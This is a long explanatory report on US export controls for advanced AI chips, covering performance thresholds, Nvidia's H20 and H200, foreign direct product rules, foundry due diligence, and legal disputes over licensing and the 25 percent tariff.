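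Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it performs only 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the threshold for 3A090.b.1, and its density of 2.9 keeps it out of 3A090.b.2. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But Nvidia could give the H20 the full connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second because the connection test was gone.

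### Gaming cards and advance notice

The RTX 4090 is a video game graphics card that AI developers can also use. It performs about 661 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has a die of 608 square millimeters. In 2022, its slow connections kept it outside 3A090.

BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. This keeps most gaming cards out of the control, even those with very high performance density. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, so it does not qualify for the exclusion. Nvidia then introduced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with fewer active processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

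BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for chips such as the RTX 4090. It covers gaming chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more and data-center chips in 3A090.b, but not data-center chips in 3A090.a. To ship an eligible chip to China, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS in advance. BIS and other departments then have 25 days to decide whether to allow the shipment. The exception does not cover military buyers or uses.

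The distinction depends partly on how a company markets its product. A dense chip with a TPP of 4,000 falls under 3A090.a if its maker sells it for data centers but is outside 3A090 if sold for gaming. The exclusion does not prevent a buyer from putting gaming cards in a data center, although separate controls on end uses and end users may apply.

### Computers and supercomputers

Under 4A090, a computer is controlled if it contains even one chip at or above the 3A090.a limit. One company called this excessive for a civilian product that contained only one such chip. BIS refused to change the rule, because buyers could otherwise obtain controlled chips by ordering them inside larger products. It confirmed that the entry covers only general-purpose computers. Routers, switches and DNA sequencers fall under other parts of the list.

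The earlier limits on computers remained in ECCN 4A003, which still used adjusted peak performance, but by late 2023 the threshold had risen to 70 weighted teraflops, from 0.75 in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that 4A003 measures performance across multiple chips, whereas 3A090 and 4A090 depend on a single chip. A computer that exceeds both limits belongs in 4A003.z.

A limit on single chips raises the old problem of clusters, since a buyer can connect thousands of chips that are each below the limit. BIS partly addressed this in 2022 with an end-use control on supercomputers in China, which it later extended to other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.)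 About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

The supercomputer rule can apply to ordinary parts that would otherwise need no license, but whether it does depends on what the exporter knows. BIS does not expect exporters to obtain a statement from every computer user in China. A buyer could also avoid the rule by spreading the machines over a space larger than the volume limit, and BIS has said that computers linked over long distances through the internet do not count as a supercomputer. The definition does not measure the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI depends on, so the 64-bit figure for a cluster of H20s would be a very poor guide to its usefulness for AI.

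### Software and technology for the chips

BIS also controlled the software and technology needed to develop and make this hardware. It extended three existing entries and created a new one, 4D090:

| ECCN | What it covers in relation to AI chips |
|---|---|
| 3D001 | Software specially designed to develop or produce 3A090 chips |
| 3E001 | Technology to develop or produce 3A090 chips |
| 4D090 | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce 4A090 computers |
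| 4E001 | Technology for 4A090 computers and the software in 4D090 |

A chip's circuit design or a factory's process instructions could fall under 3E001. These entries do not cover an AI model that only runs on the chip, because the model is not software for developing or producing chips. BIS later tried to control model weights through a separate entry.

The 2022 rule also required a license to send certain 3A090 designs from China to any other country if a company headquartered in China had developed them with particular US-controlled software. Chinese chip designers often depend on foreign factories, so the requirement let BIS intervene before production. BIS advised companies outside China to check that a license existed before they worked with such a design.

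In this part of the rule, BIS mistakenly left 4E001 technology under an older national security control as well as the new one, so exporters needed authorization for every country except Canada, and for deemed exports too. After a company pointed this out, BIS said it had not intended the result and corrected it in 2023.

### High-bandwidth memory

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but not how fast it can read data from memory. This omission matters for AI because a chip generating a language model's answer has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, and may spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads about 4 terabytes per second, while a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. The H20 can therefore run a finished model well with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, though it is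 much worse than the H100 at training one.

AI chips get these speeds from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies placed close to the processor. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this memory to the list as 3A090.c, and exporters had to comply from December 31. BIS justified the control by saying that the memory is needed for advanced AI models and supercomputers, which could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, or make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

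The entry covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Bandwidth density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack. For example, a stack that transfers 400 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimeters has a density of about 3.6. Every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded the limit.

BIS did not apply 3A090.c to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing. The memory in an H20 therefore did not bring the H20 under control. The new entry mainly affected Chinese companies such as Huawei, which needed separate memory stacks to build their own AI chips.

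### Manufacturing equipment and American workers

Restricting chip sales achieves less if China can make equivalent chips. In October 2022, BIS also created 3B090 for certain machines for making advanced chips. One paragraph covered machines that deposit tungsten or cobalt one atomic layer at a time and can fill openings narrower than 40 nanometers without gaps. In 2023, BIS moved these controls to 3B001 and 3B002, added more machines, and extended the license requirement to Macau and all of Group D:5. It added more equipment in December 2024 after finding that Chinese companies were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology or components.

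BIS also barred US persons from shipping certain items to advanced chip factories in China, or servicing those items there, without a license, even when the items were not otherwise subject to the EAR. Chipmaking is not among the six subjects for which section 4812 allows controls on Americans' activities. BIS connected chipmaking to those subjects by arguing that advanced chips "could" support work on weapons of mass destruction in China, and that an American engineer often had no way to find out whether they did.

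One company objected that a theory about weapons was no reason to require a license from someone who knew only of a civilian use. BIS pointed to similar older rules, such as one that since about 2004 had required a license for certain rocket and drone projects if the exporter could not determine the vehicle's range. BIS acknowledged that some of the chip work might have nothing to do with weapons, but said applicants could explain this when applying.

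The restriction on the work of US persons was the rule's most ambitious use of the 2018 Act. BIS had a clear basis for putting chips and machines on the control list because they are exported items. To restrict what US persons could do, it needed a link to weapons, and it relied on a possible link. If that is enough, the list in section 4812 does little to limit BIS's power over Americans who work with any advanced dual-use technology.

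### The problem of a fixed line

Companies can use a published limit to work out exactly how far they have to reduce a chip's performance. Nvidia introduced the A800 within weeks of the first rule and the H20 within months of the second, each time reducing only what the formula measured. BIS had defended the immediate start of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But those buyers could still buy A800s for about a year, and H800s for several months, before the revised limits took effect.

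In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that enabled China to do AI work, she would control it "the very next day." The government did not require licenses for the H20 until April 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would review the limits regularly and change them when necessary. It also made them harder to design around by adding the density measure and a second, lower tier. After these changes, chips had to give up more performance to stay below the limits. The H800 had kept all of the H100's processing power for AI, while the H20 kept about 15 percent.

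A fixed limit also becomes outdated when ordinary products improve, as happened with the computer controls of the 1990s. BIS excluded weaker gaming chips partly for this reason, but the exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card introduced in January 2025, exceeds that limit with a TPP of about 6,700.

Whether a fixed performance threshold is a fault depends on the purpose of the control. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States would no longer try to stay just a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would seek "as large of a lead as possible." If that is the aim, a fixed threshold serves it, because the gap between what China can buy and what others can buy grows as American chips improve. The threshold becomes pointless only when Chinese companies can make enough chips above it, or buy them from a supplier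 the controls do not cover. In 2023, BIS called the items it had listed "key gateway items" that China did not make, and asked the public for evidence of Chinese capabilities.

### The effect on Chinese computing capacity

By 2025, China had much less AI computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75 percent of their total computing performance, and China had 15 percent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to conceal what they have. American companies had also invested far more in data centers, so the controls cannot account for the whole difference.

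Chinese production had not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions of data-center chips a year. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy. The controls on equipment and memory may also have limited Huawei's production at least as much as 3A090 limited imports.

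Smuggling reduced the effect of the chip controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports, court cases and other indirect evidence. If the median is about right, the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 was not far below Huawei's maximum output for 2025.

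## Foreign-made chips and foreign-owned buyers

Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that 3A090 covers. Nvidia and its American competitors design their chips and order them from a foundry, which manufactures other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A finished chip may go from Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore without entering the United States, and it may contain no American parts. BIS claims authority over such chips under the foreign direct product rule because of the technology and equipment used to make them.

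### The direct product rule for chips

The EAR contain more than ten direct product rules, each for different goods, destinations or buyers. The rule for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h), has a product test and a destination test.

To meet the product test, an item must first be of the right kind. It must be a 3A090 chip, a 4A090 computer, one of the related .z items, or technology for 3A090 or 4A090 products. It must also have one of two links to the United States:

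- Its maker produced it directly from technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 27 listed ECCNs.
- A plant outside the United States produced it, and the plant or a "major component" of the plant is itself the direct product of US-origin technology or software under those ECCNs.

BIS defines a major component as equipment that is essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. One essential machine based on listed American technology is therefore enough, even if a foreign company built it. BIS asserted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that nobody can produce the most advanced chips without American technology, software and tools. If that is right, the rule covers every chip that meets the limits in 3A090, including those from a factory in Shanghai that uses American machines.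 However, BIS has little practical means of stopping a sale between two Chinese companies.

The destination test now excludes almost nothing. An item meets it if there is "knowledge" that the item is going to "any location worldwide," or that someone will build it into a controlled product going anywhere. The test was narrower in 2022, when it covered chips going to China. In 2023 BIS extended it to more countries and to companies with headquarters or parents in China, wherever those companies were.

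Suppose an Israeli company designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and a data-center operator in Vietnam buys it.

| Element | Requirement | The Israeli chip |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | 3A090, 4A090, a .z item or related technology | A TPP of 5,000 puts it in 3A090.a |
| Link to the United States | Listed technology or software, or one essential machine based on it | The foundry uses such machines |
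| Destination | Anywhere | Vietnam |
| Knowledge | Awareness, or a high probability, that the item is going there | The foundry has the delivery address |

The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, and its shipment to Vietnam is a reexport even though nobody exported the chip from the United States. The shipment needs a license because Vietnam is one of the countries to which BIS extended the chip controls in 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS at first reviewed applications for these countries under a presumption of approval, unless the destination was under a US arms embargo or the buyer had its headquarters or parent in a country that was.

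A company that buys a chip from a distributor may not know how the foundry made it. BIS has published a model certificate that suppliers can use to state that an item would be subject to the EAR, but they do not have to provide one, and BIS does not treat it as a substitute for the buyer's own checks. BIS may also notify a company directly that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under these rules, whereas an ordinary is-informed letter tells a company only that it needs a license.

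In October 2023, BIS put 13 Chinese companies and organizations involved in developing AI chips on the Entity List with the marking "footnote 4." A foreign-made item with the necessary link to American technology is subject to the EAR if one of them is a party to the sale, or if the item will go into something one of them makes or orders. This applies even to a chip far below the performance limits in 3A090. In January 2025, BIS also wrote a direct product rule for AI model weights.

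### American content and American methods

The de minimis rule, the older way of applying US export controls to foreign-made goods, depends on how much controlled American content a product contains. For example, a German machine worth $100,000 might contain $20,000 worth of controlled American parts. That 20 percent share is below the 25 percent limit for China but above the 10 percent limit for Iran, so the rule covers exports of the machine to Iran but not to China. If the German company switches to non-American suppliers for half of those parts, the share falls to 10 percent and the rule no longer covers exports to Iran either.

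The foundry in Taiwan cannot free its chips from the rule by reducing their American content, which may already be zero, because they are still direct products. To take a 3A090 chip outside the rule, the foundry would have to replace every essential machine based on listed American technology, and the designer would have to do without listed American software. A 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

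### Buyers with a parent in China

BIS created the headquarters test in October 2023 to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. Section 744.23(a)(3) required a license to send advanced chips and computers anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A cloud company incorporated in Singapore, with Singaporean managers and customers, comes under the test if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, even if there are several holding companies in between. Crowell & Moring therefore advises sellers to trace who ultimately owns their customers.

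During the pipeline dispute of 1982, the Reagan administration relied on American ownership to make European subsidiaries obey US law. The headquarters test instead uses the parent's location to decide who may receive a controlled item. This is easier to defend because, if the United States has authority over the chip, it can decide which buyers need a license, and the main duty to comply falls on the seller. The harder legal question is whether the United States has authority over the chip.

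The word "for" has caused a separate dispute. Many companies thought the test covered only Chinese-owned companies that received the chips. In November 2026, BIS stated that the control had "never been limited" to them. It argued that the phrase "for an entity" also covered a Chinese company that bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

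National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticizes this reading as retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote computing. The wording gives BIS some support, since a purchase by a middleman for a Chinese company is naturally a purchase "for" that company. The reading is less natural for a customer who only rents time on someone else's chips, and nothing in the phrase suggests a 50 percent threshold. BIS's earlier advice that computing services were not subject to the EAR gave companies a reason to think that renting was lawful. It does not settle the matter, because it concerned the service, while the headquarters test applies to the shipment of chips to the data center.

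### A regulation that BIS partly enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to send the most powerful chips and computers, those in the ".a" paragraphs, almost anywhere in the world. This made a separate headquarters test for these items unnecessary, so BIS moved them from section 744.23 to section 742.6. It left the weaker ".b" items where they were.

Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but it did not amend the EAR. Exporters had to work out whether the headquarters test for .a items also no longer applied. If it didn't, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could buy an H100 without a license but would still need one for a weaker .b chip. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this result, but it followed from the test's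 new position in the regulations.

In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO concluded that the press release suspending the regulation was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and GAO found that no exception applied. The 2018 Act lets BIS issue most rules without public comment, but this did not excuse BIS from sending the rule to Congress.

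The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. If so, companies that relied on the press release were violating a binding regulation when they shipped chips, and trusting BIS not to enforce it. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) said the decision would probably have little practical effect because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record.

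BIS issued its guidance on Sunday, May 31, stating that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had never stopped applying. The promise not to enforce excluded .a items for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. So for several months, BIS enforced the same paragraph of section 742.6 against some buyers but not others, and exporters could not have known which from the regulation alone.

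The guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of the chips they had "until further notice." BIS did not define a bona fide operator. It offered no similar protection to companies that had sold .a chips to Chinese subsidiaries since May 2025. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have broken the rules to consider disclosing it.

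On June 17, BIS added a question and answer on whether the guidance also covered the .z entries, which include servers with encryption functions. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered 3A090.a chips and every advanced computing item that contained them. Without this clarification, a seller might have argued that the same chips needed a license in one server but not in another. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule that November.

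### The foundry's problem

A foundry can break the chip controls without knowing it. It manufactures from a customer's design, and the customer tells it how the finished chip will perform. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if the finished product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 it had concluded that this warning was inadequate, for several reasons:

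- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090.
- A customer could order a chip just below that number and have another company package it into a more powerful product.
- Contracts could prevent the foundry from examining the design file, and the file might not reveal the chip's performance anyway.

BIS also reported that Chinese companies had used intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls. It responded by relying on facts the foundry could check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can count transistors with the help of the company that packages the chip.

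Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, when a foundry or packaging company exports, reexports or transfers an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. The presumption covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. This includes modern phone processors, even though they are far below the limits in 3A090, so a foundry has to treat them as data-center AI chips until someone rebuts the presumption.

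There were originally three ways to rebut it:

- An "approved" or "authorized" company designed the chip.
- The foundry packaged the chip outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirmed the same thing.

BIS planned to allow somewhat higher transistor counts in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Rebutting the presumption does not exempt a chip from the controls. Nvidia is an approved designer, so the foundry can rely on what Nvidia tells it, but the H100 is still a 3A090.a chip because of its performance.

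### Approved and authorized designers

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. Besides chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, it included Apple, Boeing, Sony and Tesla. A second list named 24 approved packaging and testing companies, among them TSMC and Samsung. An interagency committee decides on additions, considering factors such as an applicant's ownership, its record of complying with export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo cannot apply, because BIS thought they might be pressured to give foundries false information.

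Authorized status was meant for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. To qualify, a company had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries in Groups A:1 and A:5. BIS chose these places because it expected their companies to be less likely to misrepresent a chip. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The company also had to give the foundry information about itself, and the foundry reported this to BIS every quarter along with the chips it had sold. The foundry had to complete a vetting form too, with questions such as whether any party seemed to be overpaying.

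BIS intended this status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would be authorized only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS postponed this limit to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. BIS estimated in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that the delay would lead to 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers.

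The presumption also had much less effect after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. BIS had designed the two to work together. Without that requirement, a foundry could generally ship a presumed 3A090.a chip to an independent company in Japan without a license. The presumption still mattered for restricted countries and for companies with a parent in China.

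The rule of November 2026 restored the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips whose designers are neither approved by BIS nor authorized. Foundries and packaging companies now need a license to send these chips to any destination. The Israeli chip in the earlier example would therefore need a license even for a buyer in Japan, unless its designer was on the approved list. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized because Israel is not in the required country groups, and expects immediate disruption for those without approval.

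BIS also closed the two transistor-count routes to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The National Law Review stresses that location and parentage are separate tests, so a design company in Malaysia can lose these routes even if its parent is German. If that company is neither an approved nor an authorized designer, its foundry cannot rebut the presumption by showing that a chip has few enough transistors.

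### Jurisdiction over chips made abroad

Critics object mainly to the idea that using an American machine gives the United States authority over everything the machine produces. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, discussing even broader rules on chipmaking equipment that rest on the same principle, calls that principle "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction." The European Community made a similar objection in 1982, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality. Buyers of a machine normally expect to own what they make with it, and a foundry in Taiwan is subject to Taiwan's own export laws.

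Those laws may conflict with the American ones. Under section 734.12 of the EAR, complying with foreign law does not excuse a company from complying with the EAR, and complying with the EAR does not excuse it from complying with foreign law. A foundry could therefore face penalties in one country for obeying the other's law. BIS makes an exception for another government's controls in one case. It removes the de minimis limit for certain chipmaking equipment going to advanced factories, unless the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list, as Japan and the Netherlands have done. Section 734.9(h) contains no such exception for chips from Taiwan.

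BIS can first cite section 4812 of the 2018 Act, whose power over "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" extends to foreign persons. BIS cited that section, along with section 4813, when it extended the designers' deadline. The purposes in section 4811, such as keeping items out of military programs that threaten the United States, also do not distinguish between domestic and foreign-made goods.

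The history of the rule also supports BIS. The EAR already covered some foreign direct products in 2018, and Congress kept those regulations in force through section 4826. Congress would probably not have done so if it believed that foreign-made products could never be subject to US jurisdiction.

This argument is weaker for the chip rule than for the older one. The older rule, now in section 734.9(b), applies only to items that are under national security controls, are going to certain countries, and are made using American technology sensitive enough to require written assurances. The chip rule uses a much longer list of technologies and applies worldwide. Congress accepted the principle when it kept the narrow rule, but it did not necessarily approve every later extension. Congress also left the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" undefined, so BIS has used its own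 regulations to specify what creates that jurisdiction.

On balance, the text favors BIS, because Congress knew about direct product rules and chose broad words. Section 4821 also limits judicial review, so a foreign company would have difficulty getting a court to decide otherwise. Foundries have a stronger reason to comply than the legal argument. A company that defies BIS risks losing access to American equipment and software, as the pipeline suppliers did in 1982, and an advanced foundry cannot easily work without them. This dependence also gives foundries a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

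## Licenses for the H20 and H200 in China

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license until April 2025. It had almost no chance of getting a license for the far more powerful H200 until January 2026. The US government made both changes without changing either chip's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The H20 stayed below the limits in ECCN 3A090, and the H200 stayed in 3A090.a.

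### The H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, Nvidia (2025) reported. The company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Fortune (2025). BIS can impose such a requirement by is-informed letter, without rewriting 3A090.

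The government reversed the policy within months and began issuing H20 licenses in July. In August, the Trump administration announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's licensed sales. President Trump said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something."

Officials had not worked out how to collect the money. The White House said the arrangement was "still being ironed out," Morales reported in *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality*. A BIS official said the payment was not a condition of the licenses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). According to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*, Nvidia told investors that officials had said they expected payment but had published no regulation,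 and it warned that the demand "may subject us to litigation."

China's government then told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. This left about 700,000 H20s idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter Nvidia reported that November. If the 15 percent share had applied to all of those sales, the US government would have received about $7.5 million.

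### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. BIS changed its review policy on January 15, 2026, and now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with its working memory.

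BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both ceilings. The table uses the manufacturers' published specifications and adds Nvidia's newer B200 for comparison.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

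The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800 and about three quarters of the new ceiling. AMD's MI325X is within half a percent of that ceiling, so BIS probably chose the number to fit that chip.

An applicant must also show that exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of US shipments of the same product. In the rule's introduction, the limit is based on the number of shipments, while in its binding text it is based on the total TPP shipped since the product first went on sale. For a single model, the results are the same. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed for China and never sold in the United States would have an allowance of zero.

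The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Dong (2026) points out in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing processes as Nvidia's newer chips, so making more H200s could mean making fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia could meet the condition more easily with chips it already had than with new production, but it planned to use both, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

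An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch to check that the chips do not exceed the processing power, memory and connection speeds stated in the application.

Other conditions concern who uses the chips after delivery. The buyer must have procedures to keep military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, including companies with a parent there. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. BIS can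 therefore use a chip license to restrict the transfer of a model's weights, even if it has no separate control on the model.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, that would be a reexport, and BIS would still presume denial. It would also presume denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the parent could get a license for the same chips at home.

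### The legal dispute over the government's share

Trump imposed the 25 percent through a tariff the day before the BIS rule, which does not mention it. The government collects the tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. Trump relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to "adjust the imports" of goods when the Commerce Department finds that those imports threaten national security.

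Opponents cite section 4815(c) of the 2018 Act, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. They have to show that the payment is a fee and is connected with an application. The provision does not name BIS or limit the ban to fees charged under the 2018 Act, so a payment collected by customs could still violate it. Dong argues that the tariff is the price of getting a license and that the government has only changed where it collects the money.

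Supporters can answer that the tariff covers imports whether or not anyone applies for a license. It might cover some chips for use in the United States and would not cover chips made there and sold to China. But the proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses, which weakens this defense. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the question debatable and found no court decision interpreting the fee ban.

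Opponents also question whether section 232 allows this tariff. The Commerce Department found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, and a tariff on chips that are only passing through on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs." Supporters reply that companies could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on tariffs. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that the president could use section 232 to impose license fees on imports. In February 2026 it held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and contrasted that law with section 232.

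The constitutional objection would remain even if section 232 allowed the tariff. Under the Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A challenger would have to establish three things:

- The charge is a tax and not a user fee, meaning payment for a government service.
- The chips are exported from a US state.
- The charge falls on their export.

The charge does not look like a user fee, because the government takes a percentage of the chips' value regardless of what its services cost. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western, told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how anyone could call the earlier 15 percent arrangement a user fee.

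Whether the chips are exported from a state depends on their route. The Cato Institute considered the constitutional argument weaker for chips that never enter the United States, which would include H20s shipped directly from Taiwan. The H200s have to pass through the United States for testing, which lets the government tax them as imports but also makes them exports from a US state when they leave.

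The last point is the hardest to predict. The government collects the money on import, and the Supreme Court allows general taxes that happen to affect exporters. But the Court has struck down taxes on bills of lading and marine insurance for exports because these are so closely tied to exporting. If the tariff in practice applies only to chips bound for China, which would not enter the United States without the BIS testing requirement, the opponents have the better argument. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) criticized the earlier arrangement but said such deals "may technically pass legal scrutiny."

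A court might never decide whether the arrangement is legal, because Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue. The government could respond by refusing their licenses. Dong argues that competing chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers who face delays and states that lose tax revenue could sue instead. She believes a court could hear a claim that BIS had violated a clear ban, such as the one on fees, despite the 2018 Act's limits on judicial review. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement, but they asked only for access to its records.

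### Arguments about the policy

Huang had long argued that export controls would help Chinese chipmakers by shutting American companies out of the market. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that the administration stressed that the chips it was allowing were generations behind the latest ones. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials apparently hoped selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

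The H200's age is a weak reason to allow its sale if Chinese buyers have nothing better. Chinese chips had not matched its performance, and it was roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports.

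Other critics objected to the payment itself. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that licensing decisions should depend on national security analysis and that revenue would distort them. The Tax Policy Center said companies might use political influence to win exemptions their competitors could not get. It also expected the government to raise relatively little money. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said Trump had made export controls "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

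### What reached China

Nvidia had hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Routing the chips this way allowed the US government to collect its share, but it may also have made them harder to sell.

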